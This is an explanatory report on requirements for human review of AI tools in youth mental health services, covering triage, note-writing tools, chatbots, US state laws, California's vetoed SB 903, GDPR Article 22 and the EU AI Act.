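# Human oversight of AI in youth mental health care: why professionals must review what it produces, and who answers for the result

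## What does it mean for AI to assist rather than decide in youth mental health care?

Youth mental health care is the assessment, support and treatment of mental health problems in people from childhood to about age 25. Clinics, schools and online services provide it, and most of the staff belong to professions that require a licence or registration, such as psychology, psychiatry, nursing, social work and counselling. Services have recently begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) in this work. Software can estimate which children are likely to develop a problem, suggest how soon a team should see them, draft appointment notes and, in some trials, talk with the young person directly. Laws and professional bodies increasingly prohibit such software from making decisions but allow it to assist professionals.

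How much that rule requires depends on the decision, and caring for one young person involves many decisions.

### From referral to discharge

The *CAMHS Operational Guideline 2025* (2025), from Ireland's public health service, the HSE, sets out the country's pathway in unusual detail. CAMHS stands for child and adolescent mental health services in both Ireland and the UK. In Ireland, these are specialist teams for under-18s with moderate to severe disorders. A team may include psychologists, nurses, social workers, occupational therapists and family therapists, with a consultant psychiatrist as clinical lead. Children with milder problems go to primary care, school psychologists or community services.

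The path starts when a family doctor (GP), paediatrician or other approved professional sees the young person and sends the team a referral form. The form covers the problem, its history, the family, any risks, and how the child and the parents see the situation. Every working day, someone on the team reads the new forms in consultation with the psychiatrist. The guideline calls this first reading "screening". Elsewhere in health care, screening means checking a whole group, such as a school year, for signs of a problem to find those who need a full assessment.

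The next step is triage, which determines how urgently a person should be seen and by which service. The Irish teams use three categories. An emergency involves highly acute symptoms and a significant risk to the young person's safety, and the referrer should phone the team directly. An urgent referral, where the young person is likely to get considerably worse without treatment, should get a response within three working days. A routine referral should lead to an appointment within 12 weeks, though in 2024 the teams saw only 62.4% of new and repeat referrals in that time. The team reviews routine referrals at a weekly meeting and can make them more urgent or decline them. It can do this before any of its members has met the young person. The decision is based on written information that a model can also process, though the team sometimes calls the school or the parents when the form leaves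 too much out.

A professional then meets the young person for an initial assessment, which covers family and social history, education, physical health, risk, strengths, and the views of the young person and the parents. From this, the professional develops a formulation, an account of why this young person has these problems now, which guides the treatment. The HSE requires every care plan to include a formulation, but a diagnosis only if there is one. Treatment follows the plan, which the team reviews at least every six months. At discharge, the GP, the referrer and the parents get a written summary.

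### Five kinds of tool

AI tools now exist for most of these steps, though many are still prototypes or pilots. The most useful way to group them is by what they produce.

Screening and risk models estimate how likely it is that a child has a disorder, will develop one, or will self-harm within a set time, and give the result as a number or a category. *Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care* describes several models trained to predict mental health problems from the linked health, social care and education records of 26,820 children in Wales who were receiving social care services. The best model reached an area under the curve of 0.75, which means that if it scored a random child who had a problem and a random child who did not, it would give the first the higher score about three times in four. That is accurate enough to help find children worth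 a closer look, but far too inaccurate to tell which of them is ill. The researchers also found signs of bias when they checked the models for fairness. The study used de-identified records, so nobody could have acted on any one child's score.

An algorithm's output can also have little effect on the decisions services make. The Development and Well-Being Assessment (DAWBA) uses an algorithm to turn symptom reports from several informants into probable diagnoses. In *Do Digital Diagnostic Probabilities Predict CAMHS Referral Outcomes?*, Basheer, Holland and Sayal (2026) followed 483 children aged 5 to 17 who were referred to eight English NHS trusts. The trusts rejected 54.5% of the referrals, and a high DAWBA probability did not improve a child's chance of being accepted. Among children with a high probability of an emotional disorder, 54% were rejected. The triage teams may have given the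 probabilities little weight or not had them to hand, but in either case the algorithm was not deciding which children were accepted.

Clinical decision support goes further than a score by giving a professional information or a recommendation about a particular patient. The Norwegian prototype IDDEAS presents the national guideline for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) as a decision tree. The clinician marks whether the patient meets a criterion, and the screen shows what to assess next. In *Clinical decision support system for child and adolescent mental health services*, Clausen, Pant and colleagues (2026) had 68 psychologists and psychiatrists try it on invented patients. Only these two professions may diagnose mental disorders in Norway. The participants liked seeing the guideline and the patient's details side by side, but disliked having to take the steps in a fixed order.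 The prototype is rule-based, and the project team plans to add machine learning.

Other decision-support tools help with triage itself. *Service Urgency for Children and Youth* (Stewart, Withers and Poss, 2026) describes an algorithm that uses routine clinical information to identify children whose need is urgent or an emergency. CHRONOSIG, a British project for mental health services in general, suggests a triage outcome from the referral documents and any earlier notes. According to *AI assisted triage of UK patients in mental health care services*, it learns which patient histories went with which past triage decisions. Its suggestions therefore roughly match what earlier teams would have decided, including their mistakes.

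Note-writing tools, which the NHS calls ambient voice technology, listen to the appointment and draft the paperwork. Stanton, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence ambient voice technology as a documentation assistant in psychiatry*, tested one called Anathem with ten clinicians in a London CAMHS clinic. It drafted the clinical note and a letter to the GP and the family, and median administration time per appointment fell from 27 minutes to 10. The clinicians timed themselves, and one accounted for 38% of the sessions with the tool, so the size of the saving is uncertain. Stanton, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of AI Ambient Voice Technology in Child and Adolescent Mental Health*, a preprint without peer review, then followed 37 clinicians at three sites and found a smaller saving of 28%. Satisfaction with accuracy was 69% with the tool and 85%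 without it. This difference could be due to chance, but it is in the opposite direction to the first pilot's result.

Ambient voice tools, which draft clinical notes, are probably the AI tools a young patient in Britain is most likely to meet. RCPsych (2026), the UK's Royal College of Psychiatrists, reported in May that their use was expanding rapidly across the NHS, and announced guidance with NHS England, due by September, on using them with mental health patients. South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust's *Investigating ambient voice technology as a tool to increase clinical contact time* is examining whether a tool on trial in the trust's CAMHS frees enough time for clinicians to see more patients. A draft note makes no recommendations, but its contents affect what the next reader will know about the patient. One clinician in the first London pilot also wondered whether relying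 on the tool would erode the skill of writing a formulation.

Conversational agents, or chatbots, reply to the young person. Some choose from answers that clinicians or researchers wrote in advance, some generate new text, and hybrids use generated wording to deliver approved therapeutic content. Orygen's *How effective is artificial intelligence (AI) in youth mental health interventions?* (2026), a review by an Australian youth mental health organisation, found 12 controlled trials with 2,620 people aged 12 to 25. The chatbots may ease depression and anxiety, but the reviewers rated the evidence as low certainty, and seven of the trials either did not measure harm or did not report it. Only two trials took place in clinical settings. In one trial, the participants were adolescents already triaged to outpatient care for depression or anxiety, which is about as close as this research has come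 to testing a chatbot within a care pathway.

Passive monitoring collects data without the young person having to do anything. A phone or wearable device records movement, sleep or heart rate, or a school's software scans what pupils type on school accounts, and the system alerts somebody. *A Scoping Review of AI-Driven Digital Interventions in Mental Health Care* (Ni and Jia, 2025) describes models that check for small changes in vital signs and physical activity that may mean a patient's depression or anxiety is getting worse. The review does not focus on young people, and there is less evidence for monitoring them this way than for using the other four kinds of tool.

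### What happens if no person acts?

The same kind of tool can either assist or decide. A risk score can give a psychologist one more piece of information, or it can automatically move a child down a waiting list. Some laws now list which uses are allowed, but a simpler way to tell in most cases is to ask what happens if no person acts.

With a human in the loop, each AI output remains a suggestion until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while people monitor it, sample its work and step in where they see cause. Under full automation, the system also acts by itself, but nobody has the job of watching it. Only the first arrangement stops an output from taking effect when nobody reviews it. The other two differ in whether anyone is in a position to step in, so if the person on the loop never looks, the service is in effect fully automated.

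Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, define the same terms by how involved the person is, with a human in the loop giving real-time feedback and a human on the loop supervising. They would match the arrangement to the risk and have a human in the loop for clinical decision support. They also use "human in command" for keeping ultimate authority over a system. Their example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects a model's safety predictions in a clinical trial, which looks much like a human in the loop. A person's degree of involvement is harder to judge from outside than what the system does when nobody intervenes.

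By this test, a note-writing tool normally has a human in the loop. At Great Ormond Street Hospital (GOSH), a children's hospital in London, clinicians check and edit every note and letter before it enters the record, so the tool can't complete a note without them. The chatbots in Orygen's trials were fully automated, at least during each conversation, because every reply reached the young person with no clinician or researcher involved in real time.

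Screening and monitoring tools are harder to classify as assisting or deciding because a person usually sees only the cases they flag. That person decides what to do about each flag. But when a school's software raises no alert about a pupil, or a model scores a child below the cut-off, that result takes effect at once, without review. Unless someone also checks a sample of the unflagged children, decisions about them are fully automated.

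Time limits also blur the distinction between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. If the software approves by default whatever a professional has left untouched for 48 hours, that professional is on the loop, regardless of the term used in the service's policy.

### An invented case

In this invented case, a 15-year-old girl has missed most of the last three weeks of school, and her school refers her to a CAMHS team. The form mentions poor sleep and falling marks. Its last line says that a friend told a teacher she was worried about the girl but would not say why. (This service accepts referrals from schools. In Ireland the school could not refer her itself, but an educational psychologist could after agreeing it with the GP.) A model analyses the form and her sparse health record. It gives a low risk score for self-harm in the next six months and suggests the category "routine",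 which here means a wait of up to 12 weeks. A psychologist has to sign off the triage.

If the score is right and the psychologist agrees with it, the young person gets the same appointment under all three arrangements, but the outcomes differ when the score is wrong.

As it stands, the case has a human in the loop. The psychologist opens the referral and sees the form, the score and the suggestion. He can confirm the routine wait, override the suggestion and make the referral urgent, or ring the school and ask about the friend. If he does none of these, the referral stays unsigned and the girl waits with no category, appointment or end date, so inaction is not a safe default either. He also may not read the last line of the form carefully once he has seen the word "low". People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence should make them doubt it, which researchers call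 automation bias.

If the psychologist is on the loop instead, the system classifies the girl's referral as routine within seconds and sends her family a letter with the expected wait. He gets a list of the day's triage decisions, checks perhaps one referral in ten, and receives an alert whenever a score is high. Her score is low, so he gets no alert, and her 12-week wait begins unless her referral falls into his sample or a parent or teacher rings to object.

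Under full automation, the same letter goes out, but there is no list and no sample. No professional in the service reads about the friend's worry until the girl's assessment, up to 12 weeks later, unless she gets worse before then and someone takes her to an emergency department.

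## Which laws and professional bodies require human review, and what exactly do they demand?

Where the 15-year-old girl lives determines whether a service may let a model classify her referral as routine without a professional's approval. In Ireland, EU data protection law has restricted automated decisions of this kind since 2018. Illinois bans AI from making independent therapeutic decisions, but its law does not mention triage. Tennessee's new law covers how companies describe their products, so it would not affect her referral.

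Breaking these laws can lead to a fine or to action against a professional's licence. Professional bodies have also published statements on AI, but most of these are recommendations. Both the laws and the statements use phrases such as "human oversight", which can mean anything from approving every output to being available if a patient complains.

### How often US bills require review

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI in mental health care. Agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) each regulate part of the field, and products sold for "wellness" often fall outside the authority of all of them. The states license psychologists, counsellors and other therapists, and most of the new rules come from state legislatures.

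*Governing AI in Mental Health* (Shumate, Rozenblit and colleagues, 2025) reviewed bills introduced in all 50 states between January 2022 and 19 May 2025. The search returned 793 bills. Removing duplicates and irrelevant ones left 143 that could affect AI in mental health care, but only 28 of these mentioned mental health. Many of the others regulated health care, "high-risk" AI or data privacy in general.

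Of the 143 bills, 49 required a human in the loop and 6 required oversight by licensed mental health professionals. So at least 43 of the 49 did not require the human to have a mental health licence. The researchers counted a bill as requiring a human in the loop if a person had to monitor, approve or participate in an essential part of the service. A person who only monitors is on the loop, so the number of bills that required someone to approve each output is probably well below 49.

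The proposals differed in how much human involvement they required. Bills in Oklahoma, Texas, Rhode Island and Massachusetts called for real-time supervision or continuous monitoring by professionals. Others in Illinois, Louisiana and Nevada required clinicians to verify what the AI produced. One Texas bill, HB 4455, required only that a human be available on request. Another 17 bills across the country gave people a right to human review when they appealed an AI decision. That right would help the girl only if her family knew that a model had set the 12-week wait.

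These counts cover proposed bills, and a bill with one weak sentence on oversight counts as much as one with ten pages on it. By 19 May 2025, states had enacted 20 of the 143 bills. Only Utah and New York had enacted a bill from the sample that mentioned mental health. Nevada and Illinois passed their laws within the next three months.

### Eight state laws

At least eight states have enacted laws on AI in psychotherapy. Most of these laws use the state's power to decide who may practise as a mental health professional, as Becker's Behavioral Health notes in *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). That power makes it fairly simple to ban a chatbot from calling itself a therapist. It is harder to set limits on how far a licensed therapist may rely on AI, and the comparison of statutes in the National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* shows that states have done so differently.

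| State and law | In force | Who must comply | Must a professional review the AI's output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, HB 452 | May 2025 | Companies that supply mental health chatbots | No, but the chatbot must disclose that it is AI |
| Nevada, AB 406 | July 2025 | AI companies, mental health professionals, public schools | Yes, for accuracy, and professionals may use AI for little beyond administration |
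| Illinois, HB 1806 | August 2025 | Anyone who offers therapy, including licensed professionals | Yes, for therapeutic recommendations and treatment plans |
| Vermont, H 816 | 17 June 2026 | Anyone who offers mental health services through AI | AI may not deliver the services independently |
| Tennessee, SB 1580 | 1 July 2026 | Developers and deployers of AI systems | No, the law covers advertising and claims |
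| Maine, LD 2082 | 29 July 2026 | Anyone who offers therapy, including licensed professionals | Yes, for therapeutic recommendations and treatment plans |
| Colorado, HB 26-1195 | 12 August 2026 | AI companies and psychotherapy providers | Yes, for therapeutic recommendations and treatment plans |
| Rhode Island, S 2197 | 1 January 2027 | Anyone who offers therapy, including licensed professionals | With limited exceptions, AI may not determine recommendations or plans at all |

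Colorado and Maine come close to requiring a human in the loop. Clinicians there may use AI to draft a treatment plan, but they must review and approve the draft and must not let the AI make clinical decisions independently. Illinois has a similar rule and also bans using AI to detect emotions or mental states, even if a professional would approve the result.

Illinois law does not define "review and approval". A psychologist who checks a draft plan against her own notes has complied, but one who clicks "approve" after two seconds arguably has too. However, the law holds professionals responsible for what the system produces, which gives them a reason to read it.

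Nevada bars public schools from using AI to perform the parts of a counsellor's, psychologist's or social worker's job that concern pupils' mental health. A school psychologist can probably still use AI for scheduling and other paperwork.

Utah and Tennessee do not require human review. Utah expressly permits mental health chatbots and offers a legal defence to companies that, among other things, involve licensed therapists in developing them. These therapists can prevent some bad replies, but they won't see what the chatbot sends to a particular teenager.

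Summaries of these laws sometimes disagree about what the laws ban. Becker's Behavioral Health reports that Colorado prohibits AI therapy chatbots. According to the National Law Review, which cites the statute's sections, Colorado bans companies from representing AI as a therapist but lets them offer mental health chatbots. Starting in January 2027, a separate Colorado law, HB 26-1139, will stop health plans from paying for AI psychotherapy.

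The penalties are serious for a small practice but modest for a large company. Illinois can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation, and Utah up to $2,500. Nevada can seek up to $15,000 from a company. Maine treats offering AI therapy without a licensed professional as an unfair trade practice.

This leaves the girl's case in Illinois unresolved. The model has suggested how long she should wait, but it has not written a treatment plan or talked to her. A regulator would have to decide whether that suggestion is a therapeutic decision. If it isn't, the Illinois law allows the service to automate it.

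These laws also leave gaps. Shumate and colleagues point out that a rule for licensed clinicians does not cover life coaches, peer support groups or self-help apps, and that a developer can avoid some rules by marketing its product as a wellness tool or a companion. As a result, the strictest duties apply to people who already have training and a regulator.

Several states separately regulate insurers' use of AI. According to the National Law Review, Alabama, California, Georgia, Indiana, Iowa and Nebraska are among those that ban health plans from making clinical decisions with AI unless a clinician is involved, though Georgia's ban starts in January 2027. Members of Congress have introduced similar federal bills, including the Doctors Not AI Act of 2026. These rules would apply when a plan refuses to pay for a teenager's treatment, but not when a clinic puts her on a waiting list.

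### California's vetoed bill

California came close to passing a law that explicitly required a professional's approval for triage. Senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill, SB 903, in January 2026. Its sponsors were the state's associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists, an association of behavioural health providers, and the National Union of Healthcare Workers. Jefferson Public Radio's *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice* (2026) describes the union's complaint to state regulators that Kaiser Permanente, a large health insurer and hospital operator, used an algorithm in mental health triage.

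The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing, sets out the main changes to the bill over the summer. The June version let AI generate diagnoses and treatment plans if a licensed professional reviewed and approved them, but banned it from assessing how urgently a person needed care. The July amendments allowed those assessments on the same condition. They also removed a general exemption for FDA-cleared tools, because it would have made the bill's narrower exception for chatbots redundant.

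SB 903 defined "triage or screening" as assessing a person's health concerns and symptoms to determine the urgency, nature or level of their need for psychotherapy. The model did this when it suggested "routine" for the girl, so a California clinic could have used that suggestion only after a licensed professional approved it.

The bill also required consent before AI recorded or transcribed a session. The patient or a legal representative had to agree to that specific use, which for a child could have left the choice to a parent. Accepting general terms of service did not count, and a patient who refused kept the same right to care.

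The boards that license each profession would have handled enforcement. One of them, the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists, counsellors, clinical social workers and educational psychologists, wanted further changes. Its *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists its position as "support if amended".

Supporters and opponents of the bill both pointed to the shortage of mental health professionals. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office, gives the shortage as the reason people turn to chatbots and need protection from them. The California director of TechNet, a technology industry association, told Jefferson Public Radio that the bill would put "a clinician bottleneck" in front of intake and screening tools that get patients to care faster.

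The California Hospital Association and California Medical Association objected too. They argued that part of the bill was redundant because state law already bans unlicensed people and products from providing psychotherapy. They also feared that it would restrict screening and scheduling tools that support a professional's judgement. The sponsors replied that only trained professionals can reliably pick up subtle signs of a crisis, and that the bill kept a human involved without banning AI.

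Legislators supported the bill almost unanimously. According to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), the Senate passed it 39–0 in May, the Assembly passed an amended version 74–1 on 30 August, and the Senate accepted the amendments 40–0 the next day. Padilla's press release gives the Assembly vote as 71–4. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September.

Newsom objected in his veto message, quoted by the National Law Review, that the bill would restrict the tools clinicians can use, partly because even routine screening results would need a professional's "direct approval". He also thought its definitions were too broad. *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that he feared the bill would harm legitimate clinical tools not meant to replace psychotherapy. He supported the bill's goals and invited a narrower version.

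The objection is strongest for screening. Suppose a school screens 1,000 pupils with software that flags 80. If AI may screen only with a professional's approval, a professional may have to approve the other 920 results too. Some of those will be wrong, so there is reason to check them, but approving all 920 would take many hours that professionals could otherwise spend assessing the 80 flagged pupils.

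Triage differs from screening because the service already has a referral about one particular child, and in many teams a professional already reads it. Requiring that person to approve the triage category adds little work. SB 903 used the same definition and rule for screening and triage, which made it easier to attack the whole bill over its effect on screening.

California's legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, and both houses passed SB 903 by far more than that. LegiScan lists the veto as awaiting the Senate's consideration. Padilla has said he will reintroduce the bill in the session that begins on 7 December 2026.

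### What California signed instead

Newsom did sign AB 1979, a broader bill about AI in health care. From 1 January 2027, health facilities, clinics and physicians in California must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider exercises independent clinical judgement whenever AI decision support informs a patient's care. Holland & Knight quote the definition of such support, which includes predictions and recommendations that aid decisions about the "timing of care" and so appears to cover triage.

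AB 1979 also bans providers from using AI to independently perform clinical functions reserved for licensed professionals. A violation is unprofessional conduct, and the Medical Board and other professional boards can act on it. The law exempts administrative tools such as appointment reminders.

The duty in AB 1979 is looser than the one in SB 903. Under SB 903, a professional would have had to approve each triage result, and a clinic could have proved this by recording each approval. The "reasonable steps" in AB 1979 could mean the same thing, or they could mean training staff, setting a policy and checking a sample of cases. Until a board or a court interprets the phrase, a clinic that wants to be safe will have a professional sign off on each referral, as in the invented case.

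Newsom also signed SB 503, a bill about biased decision support that takes effect on the same day as AB 1979. Developers and deployers will have to make reasonable efforts to find foreseeable risks that a system gives some groups worse access, care or outcomes, and then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. The law lists age among the protected characteristics. A clinic that uses a model trained mostly on adults to assess 12-year-olds may therefore have to look for errors specific to that age group, even if a psychologist approves every result.

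Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected health workers who disagree with AI. The bill would have banned employers from retaliating against a worker for following, or declining to follow, a decision-support system when exercising professional judgement. It also had a provision on liability. Newsom objected that its test of whether an employer had acted "solely based on" the worker's decision was impractical, and that the state's labor commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. So California will require clinics to protect independent judgement in general, but it has no specific remedy for a psychologist whose manager punishes her for overriding AI too often.

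An earlier California law, AB 3030, gives clinics a different incentive to review. Health facilities that use generative AI to write messages about a patient's clinical information must say so in the message and explain how to reach a human. Shumate and colleagues note that text reviewed by a licensed provider is exempt from some of these disclosure requirements. A family might therefore not be told that AI drafted a letter if a clinician reviewed it.

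### Data protection law in the EU and UK

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. European regulators' examples of significant decisions include those that affect access to health services. A decision that makes someone wait 12 weeks for a mental health assessment would very probably qualify.

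There are exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. These are narrower for health data, where a service generally needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The service must also protect the person's rights and interests. In most cases that includes letting the person give their own view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. A recital, which explains the regulation but is not binding by itself, adds that such decisions should not concern a child.

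For the girl in an Irish service, this makes fully automated triage unlawful unless one of those exceptions applies. Triage with a psychologist on the loop has much the same problem, because he checks only one referral in ten. If hers is not in the sample, no human has taken part in the decision about her.

Regulators' guidance on Article 22 requires meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, so adding a human reviewer does not automatically satisfy the article. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision when the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned loans, but the same reasoning could apply to a team that nearly always adopts a model's triage category.

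Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU and then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act makes it easier for organisations to automate significant decisions, as long as they tell people and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention. It also puts the test of "meaningful human involvement" into the statute and lets ministers make regulations about what counts.

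The relaxation matters less in mental health care than elsewhere because the Act still requires explicit consent or a legal basis in the public interest for decisions that use health data. A CAMHS referral consists largely of health data, so an English trust that wants software to send out routine waiting times by itself has little more freedom than before.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will add duties for the developers of "high-risk" systems and the organisations that use them. These systems include many AI medical devices and systems for emergency patient triage. The EU has postponed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as emergency triage. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, it has postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

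Article 14, on human oversight, will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires developers to help overseers stay aware of it. Another article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

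The Act does not require a psychologist to approve every output. It requires specific human confirmation only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, oversight must suit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. A clinic could satisfy Article 14 by having a trained person monitor the system and able to intervene, but still break Article 22 of the GDPR if no person took part in a particular decision.

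### The FDA's test for decision support

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat an illness is normally a medical device, and the FDA regulates it. Congress exempted some clinical decision support in 2016. To qualify, the software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
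- It gives recommendations to a health care professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

A tool like IDDEAS, the Norwegian prototype for ADHD, would do well on the last condition because the clinician can see the guideline and the criterion behind each step. A score that a model calculates from hundreds of items in a child's record is harder to defend on that condition, because the psychologist sees "low risk" but can't trace how the model reached it. A chatbot that advises a teenager fails the third condition because its user is the patient, and a wearable that analyses heart signals fails the first.

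The test determines whether the FDA regulates the product, but it does not require the professional to do the review that the software makes possible. A developer can meet the fourth condition by showing a clear explanation on the screen, even if the clinician never reads it. State law, professional licensing and malpractice claims govern what the clinician does with the recommendation.

### What professional bodies recommend

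The statement most directly about young people is the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry's *Policy Statement on the Role of AI* (2026), which the academy's council approved in June. It calls for state and federal rules on oversight, transparency, disclosure and audits, so that automated systems do not reduce needed care, systematically withhold it or "override clinical judgment".

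The reference to withheld care is relevant to youth mental health care, where access is often the main problem. An algorithm that shortens the waiting list by turning away ill children could look efficient in a clinic's statistics. But a rule against this needs a comparison with human decisions, because the study of eight English trusts found that human teams also refuse many children who are probably ill.

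The academy asks governments to act, but its statement creates no duties. The academy recommends that physicians and health systems tell patients and families when they use AI in care. It also wants developers to test their systems in varied real-world settings with the people who will use them, and to keep improving them with feedback from clinicians. It does not ask for a professional to approve every output, so a system with audits and a person on the loop could be consistent with the statement.

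Another recommendation is to publicly fund training for clinicians on AI's uses, risks and limitations. Laws that require review seldom have much effect if reviewers do not know how AI models tend to fail. In an American Psychiatric Association survey that Senator Steve Padilla's office cites, 80% of members were very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals lack adequate training in AI.

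The American Psychological Association published ethical guidance in 2025 for psychologists who provide health services. It advises them to use AI to support their decisions, remain responsible for the final decision and avoid relying on AI recommendations uncritically. The guidance is advisory, but the association can enforce its ethics code against its members, and some state licensing boards have adopted that code. Shumate and colleagues criticised both this association and the American Psychiatric Association for issuing mainly limited position statements without detailed practice guidelines.

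The World Health Organization's (WHO) 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI for health is addressed to governments, developers and health services worldwide, but has no legal force. The first of its six principles, protecting autonomy, means that humans should remain in control of health care systems and medical decisions. The guidance also recommends human supervision before and after the algorithm runs, with patients and clinicians helping to evaluate the system. A health service could follow that advice without having a psychologist read each referral, for example by testing a triage model carefully and auditing its results every month.

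## Where is the line between analysing data and making a clinical judgement?

Lawmakers in Illinois and California tried to separate data analysis from clinical judgement by listing tasks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* lets licensed professionals use AI for "administrative support" and "supplementary support", and lists what they may not let AI do. SB 903, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, copied the Act's structure and name but changed several items.

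The lists are clear about appointment reminders and treatment plans. Scores, summaries and rankings are harder to place because they look like data analysis but can determine what happens to a young person.

### Administrative and supplementary support

Both texts give the same three examples of administrative support: managing appointments and reminders, processing bills and insurance claims, and drafting general messages about logistics that contain no therapeutic advice. A letter telling the girl's family where the clinic is would count, but one advising them what to do when she refuses to go to school would not.

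Supplementary support means tasks, other than administration and therapeutic communication, that help a professional deliver therapy. Both texts include keeping records and therapy notes, finding outside resources or referrals for the client, and analysing data to track progress or identify trends. SB 903 added tools for documentation, workflow and other functions that "enhance clinical capacity", provided the professional remained responsible for every clinical decision.

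The texts differ most on tracking progress. The Illinois example covers only anonymised data, but a therapist who wants to know how one young client is doing needs data linked to that client. The Act's examples are not exhaustive, so tracking a named client may still count as supplementary support, but a professional can't be certain that it does.

Illinois also makes the analysis "subject to review by a licensed professional", which could mean that a professional may review it but does not have to. SB 903 dropped the anonymity condition and required the analysis to be "reviewed by" a professional, wording the California Board of Behavioral Sciences had requested. The board had also suggested considering mandatory review for the other supplementary tasks, including notes, but the legislature did not add that.

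### The restricted uses

Six uses appear in one or both lists of restrictions.

| What the AI does | Illinois Act | SB 903 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Makes therapeutic decisions | Banned if the AI decides independently | Only with a professional's review and approval |
| Communicates therapeutically with a client | Banned | Only with review and approval, unless the FDA has cleared the tool for that use and it complies with federal health privacy law |
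| Writes therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans | Only with review and approval | Only with review and approval |
| Produces diagnoses or assessment results | Not listed | Only with review and approval |
| Detects emotions or mental states | Banned | Only with review and approval |
| Performs triage or screening | Not listed | Only with review and approval, apart from scoring a standard questionnaire |

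The difference on emotions affects software that checks a teenager's voice for signs of low mood. A psychologist in Illinois may not use it, even as information she is free to ignore. SB 903 would have allowed a psychologist to use it if she reviewed and approved the result. The bill's June version contained the same outright ban as Illinois law, but in July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out amendments that replaced the ban with the approval rule.

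The ban is reasonable in one respect: a psychologist can check a draft treatment plan against her notes and the guidelines, but if software reports "hopelessness" from the sound of a voice, she has little except her own impression to check it against. However, the Act does not define "mental states". If depression counts as one, the ban covers most models that screen for it. If not, the ban may cover little more than software that analyses voices, faces or writing for emotions.

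Illinois's Act does not specifically address AI diagnosis, but that omission does not make it lawful. Professionals may use AI only for the two kinds of support, and the Act defines therapy as including services to diagnose, so a regulator could treat a diagnosis as a therapeutic decision. It is less certain whether triage would count as one, because it takes place before therapy starts and sometimes ends with the service declining to offer therapy.

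The two texts also cover different people. Illinois's definition of a licensed professional includes psychologists, social workers, counsellors and psychiatric nurses but excludes physicians. As written, the four restrictions bind a psychologist but not a child psychiatrist, even if both use the same software. SB 903 covered physicians who practise psychiatry, school psychologists and supervised trainees, and also applied its restrictions to companies.

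Some uses are hard to place on either list. The California board received a complaint about a therapist who used AI to guide interactions with a client during a session. The AI did not talk to the client, so the ban on therapeutic communication would not obviously apply. But if it suggested what to say next, it was probably making therapeutic recommendations, and the therapist would have had only a few seconds to review each one.

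### A late exception for questionnaires

SB 903's list of five restricted uses stayed the same from the 2 July version to the enrolled text, the final version sent to the governor. But LegiScan lists one more round of amendments, on 21 August, and the enrolled text has a subsection that the July version lacked. It names three things that AI could have done without a professional's prior approval:

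- suggest that someone who has expressed serious mental health concerns discuss them with a licensed professional
- give a person a standard screening questionnaire, score it by its fixed rules, and send the answers and the score to a licensed professional for review
- schedule appointments and send reminders, as long as this does not amount to triage or screening

The questionnaire rule also barred the software from using the answers or the score to assess the person's condition, or to inform any decision about what kind of care they needed or how urgently. This is the most precise boundary between analysis and judgement in either text.

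The PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, has nine questions, each scored from 0 to 3, so totals run from 0 to 27. Adding up the girl's answers to get 16 is scoring, while concluding from that total that she can wait 12 weeks is triage. The label "moderately severe" lies between the two, because the questionnaire's published rules attach it to totals from 15 to 19, but it also describes her condition.

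The exception partly answers the objection that SB 903 would have made school screening impractical. Software could have scored all 1,000 pupils' questionnaires without anyone's approval, but it could not have picked out 80 pupils as needing help. A professional would have had to review the scores and do that. She might have done it in minutes by sorting the scores and applying the software's cut-off, but she would have been responsible for choosing that cut-off.

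### From referral to discharge

The table below applies these categories to the care pathway. It mostly follows SB 903, which covered more of the pathway than the Illinois Act does. Neither text explains what "review and approval" should involve, so the third column suggests what a professional has to contribute for the approval to be meaningful.

| Task | What AI may produce | What the professional must add | Why |
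|---|---|---|---|
| Booking appointments | Times, reminders and directions | A rule for who gets the next free appointment | Sending a reminder needs no view of the person's health, but deciding who goes first does |
| Reading a referral | A summary with links to the original passages | Her own reading of the form | The most important detail may appear only once |
| Screening | Answers and a score | A decision about who needs a full assessment | A total can hide one alarming answer |
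| Triage | A suggested category with reasons | Her own view of the urgency, and the decision | The category determines how long an ill child waits |
| Assessment and diagnosis | A list of criteria and missing information | An interview, and a conclusion from conflicting accounts | The girl, her parents and her school may describe the same behaviour differently |
| Formulation | A timeline of events | An explanation of why she has these problems now | Events that come one after another may have no causal link |
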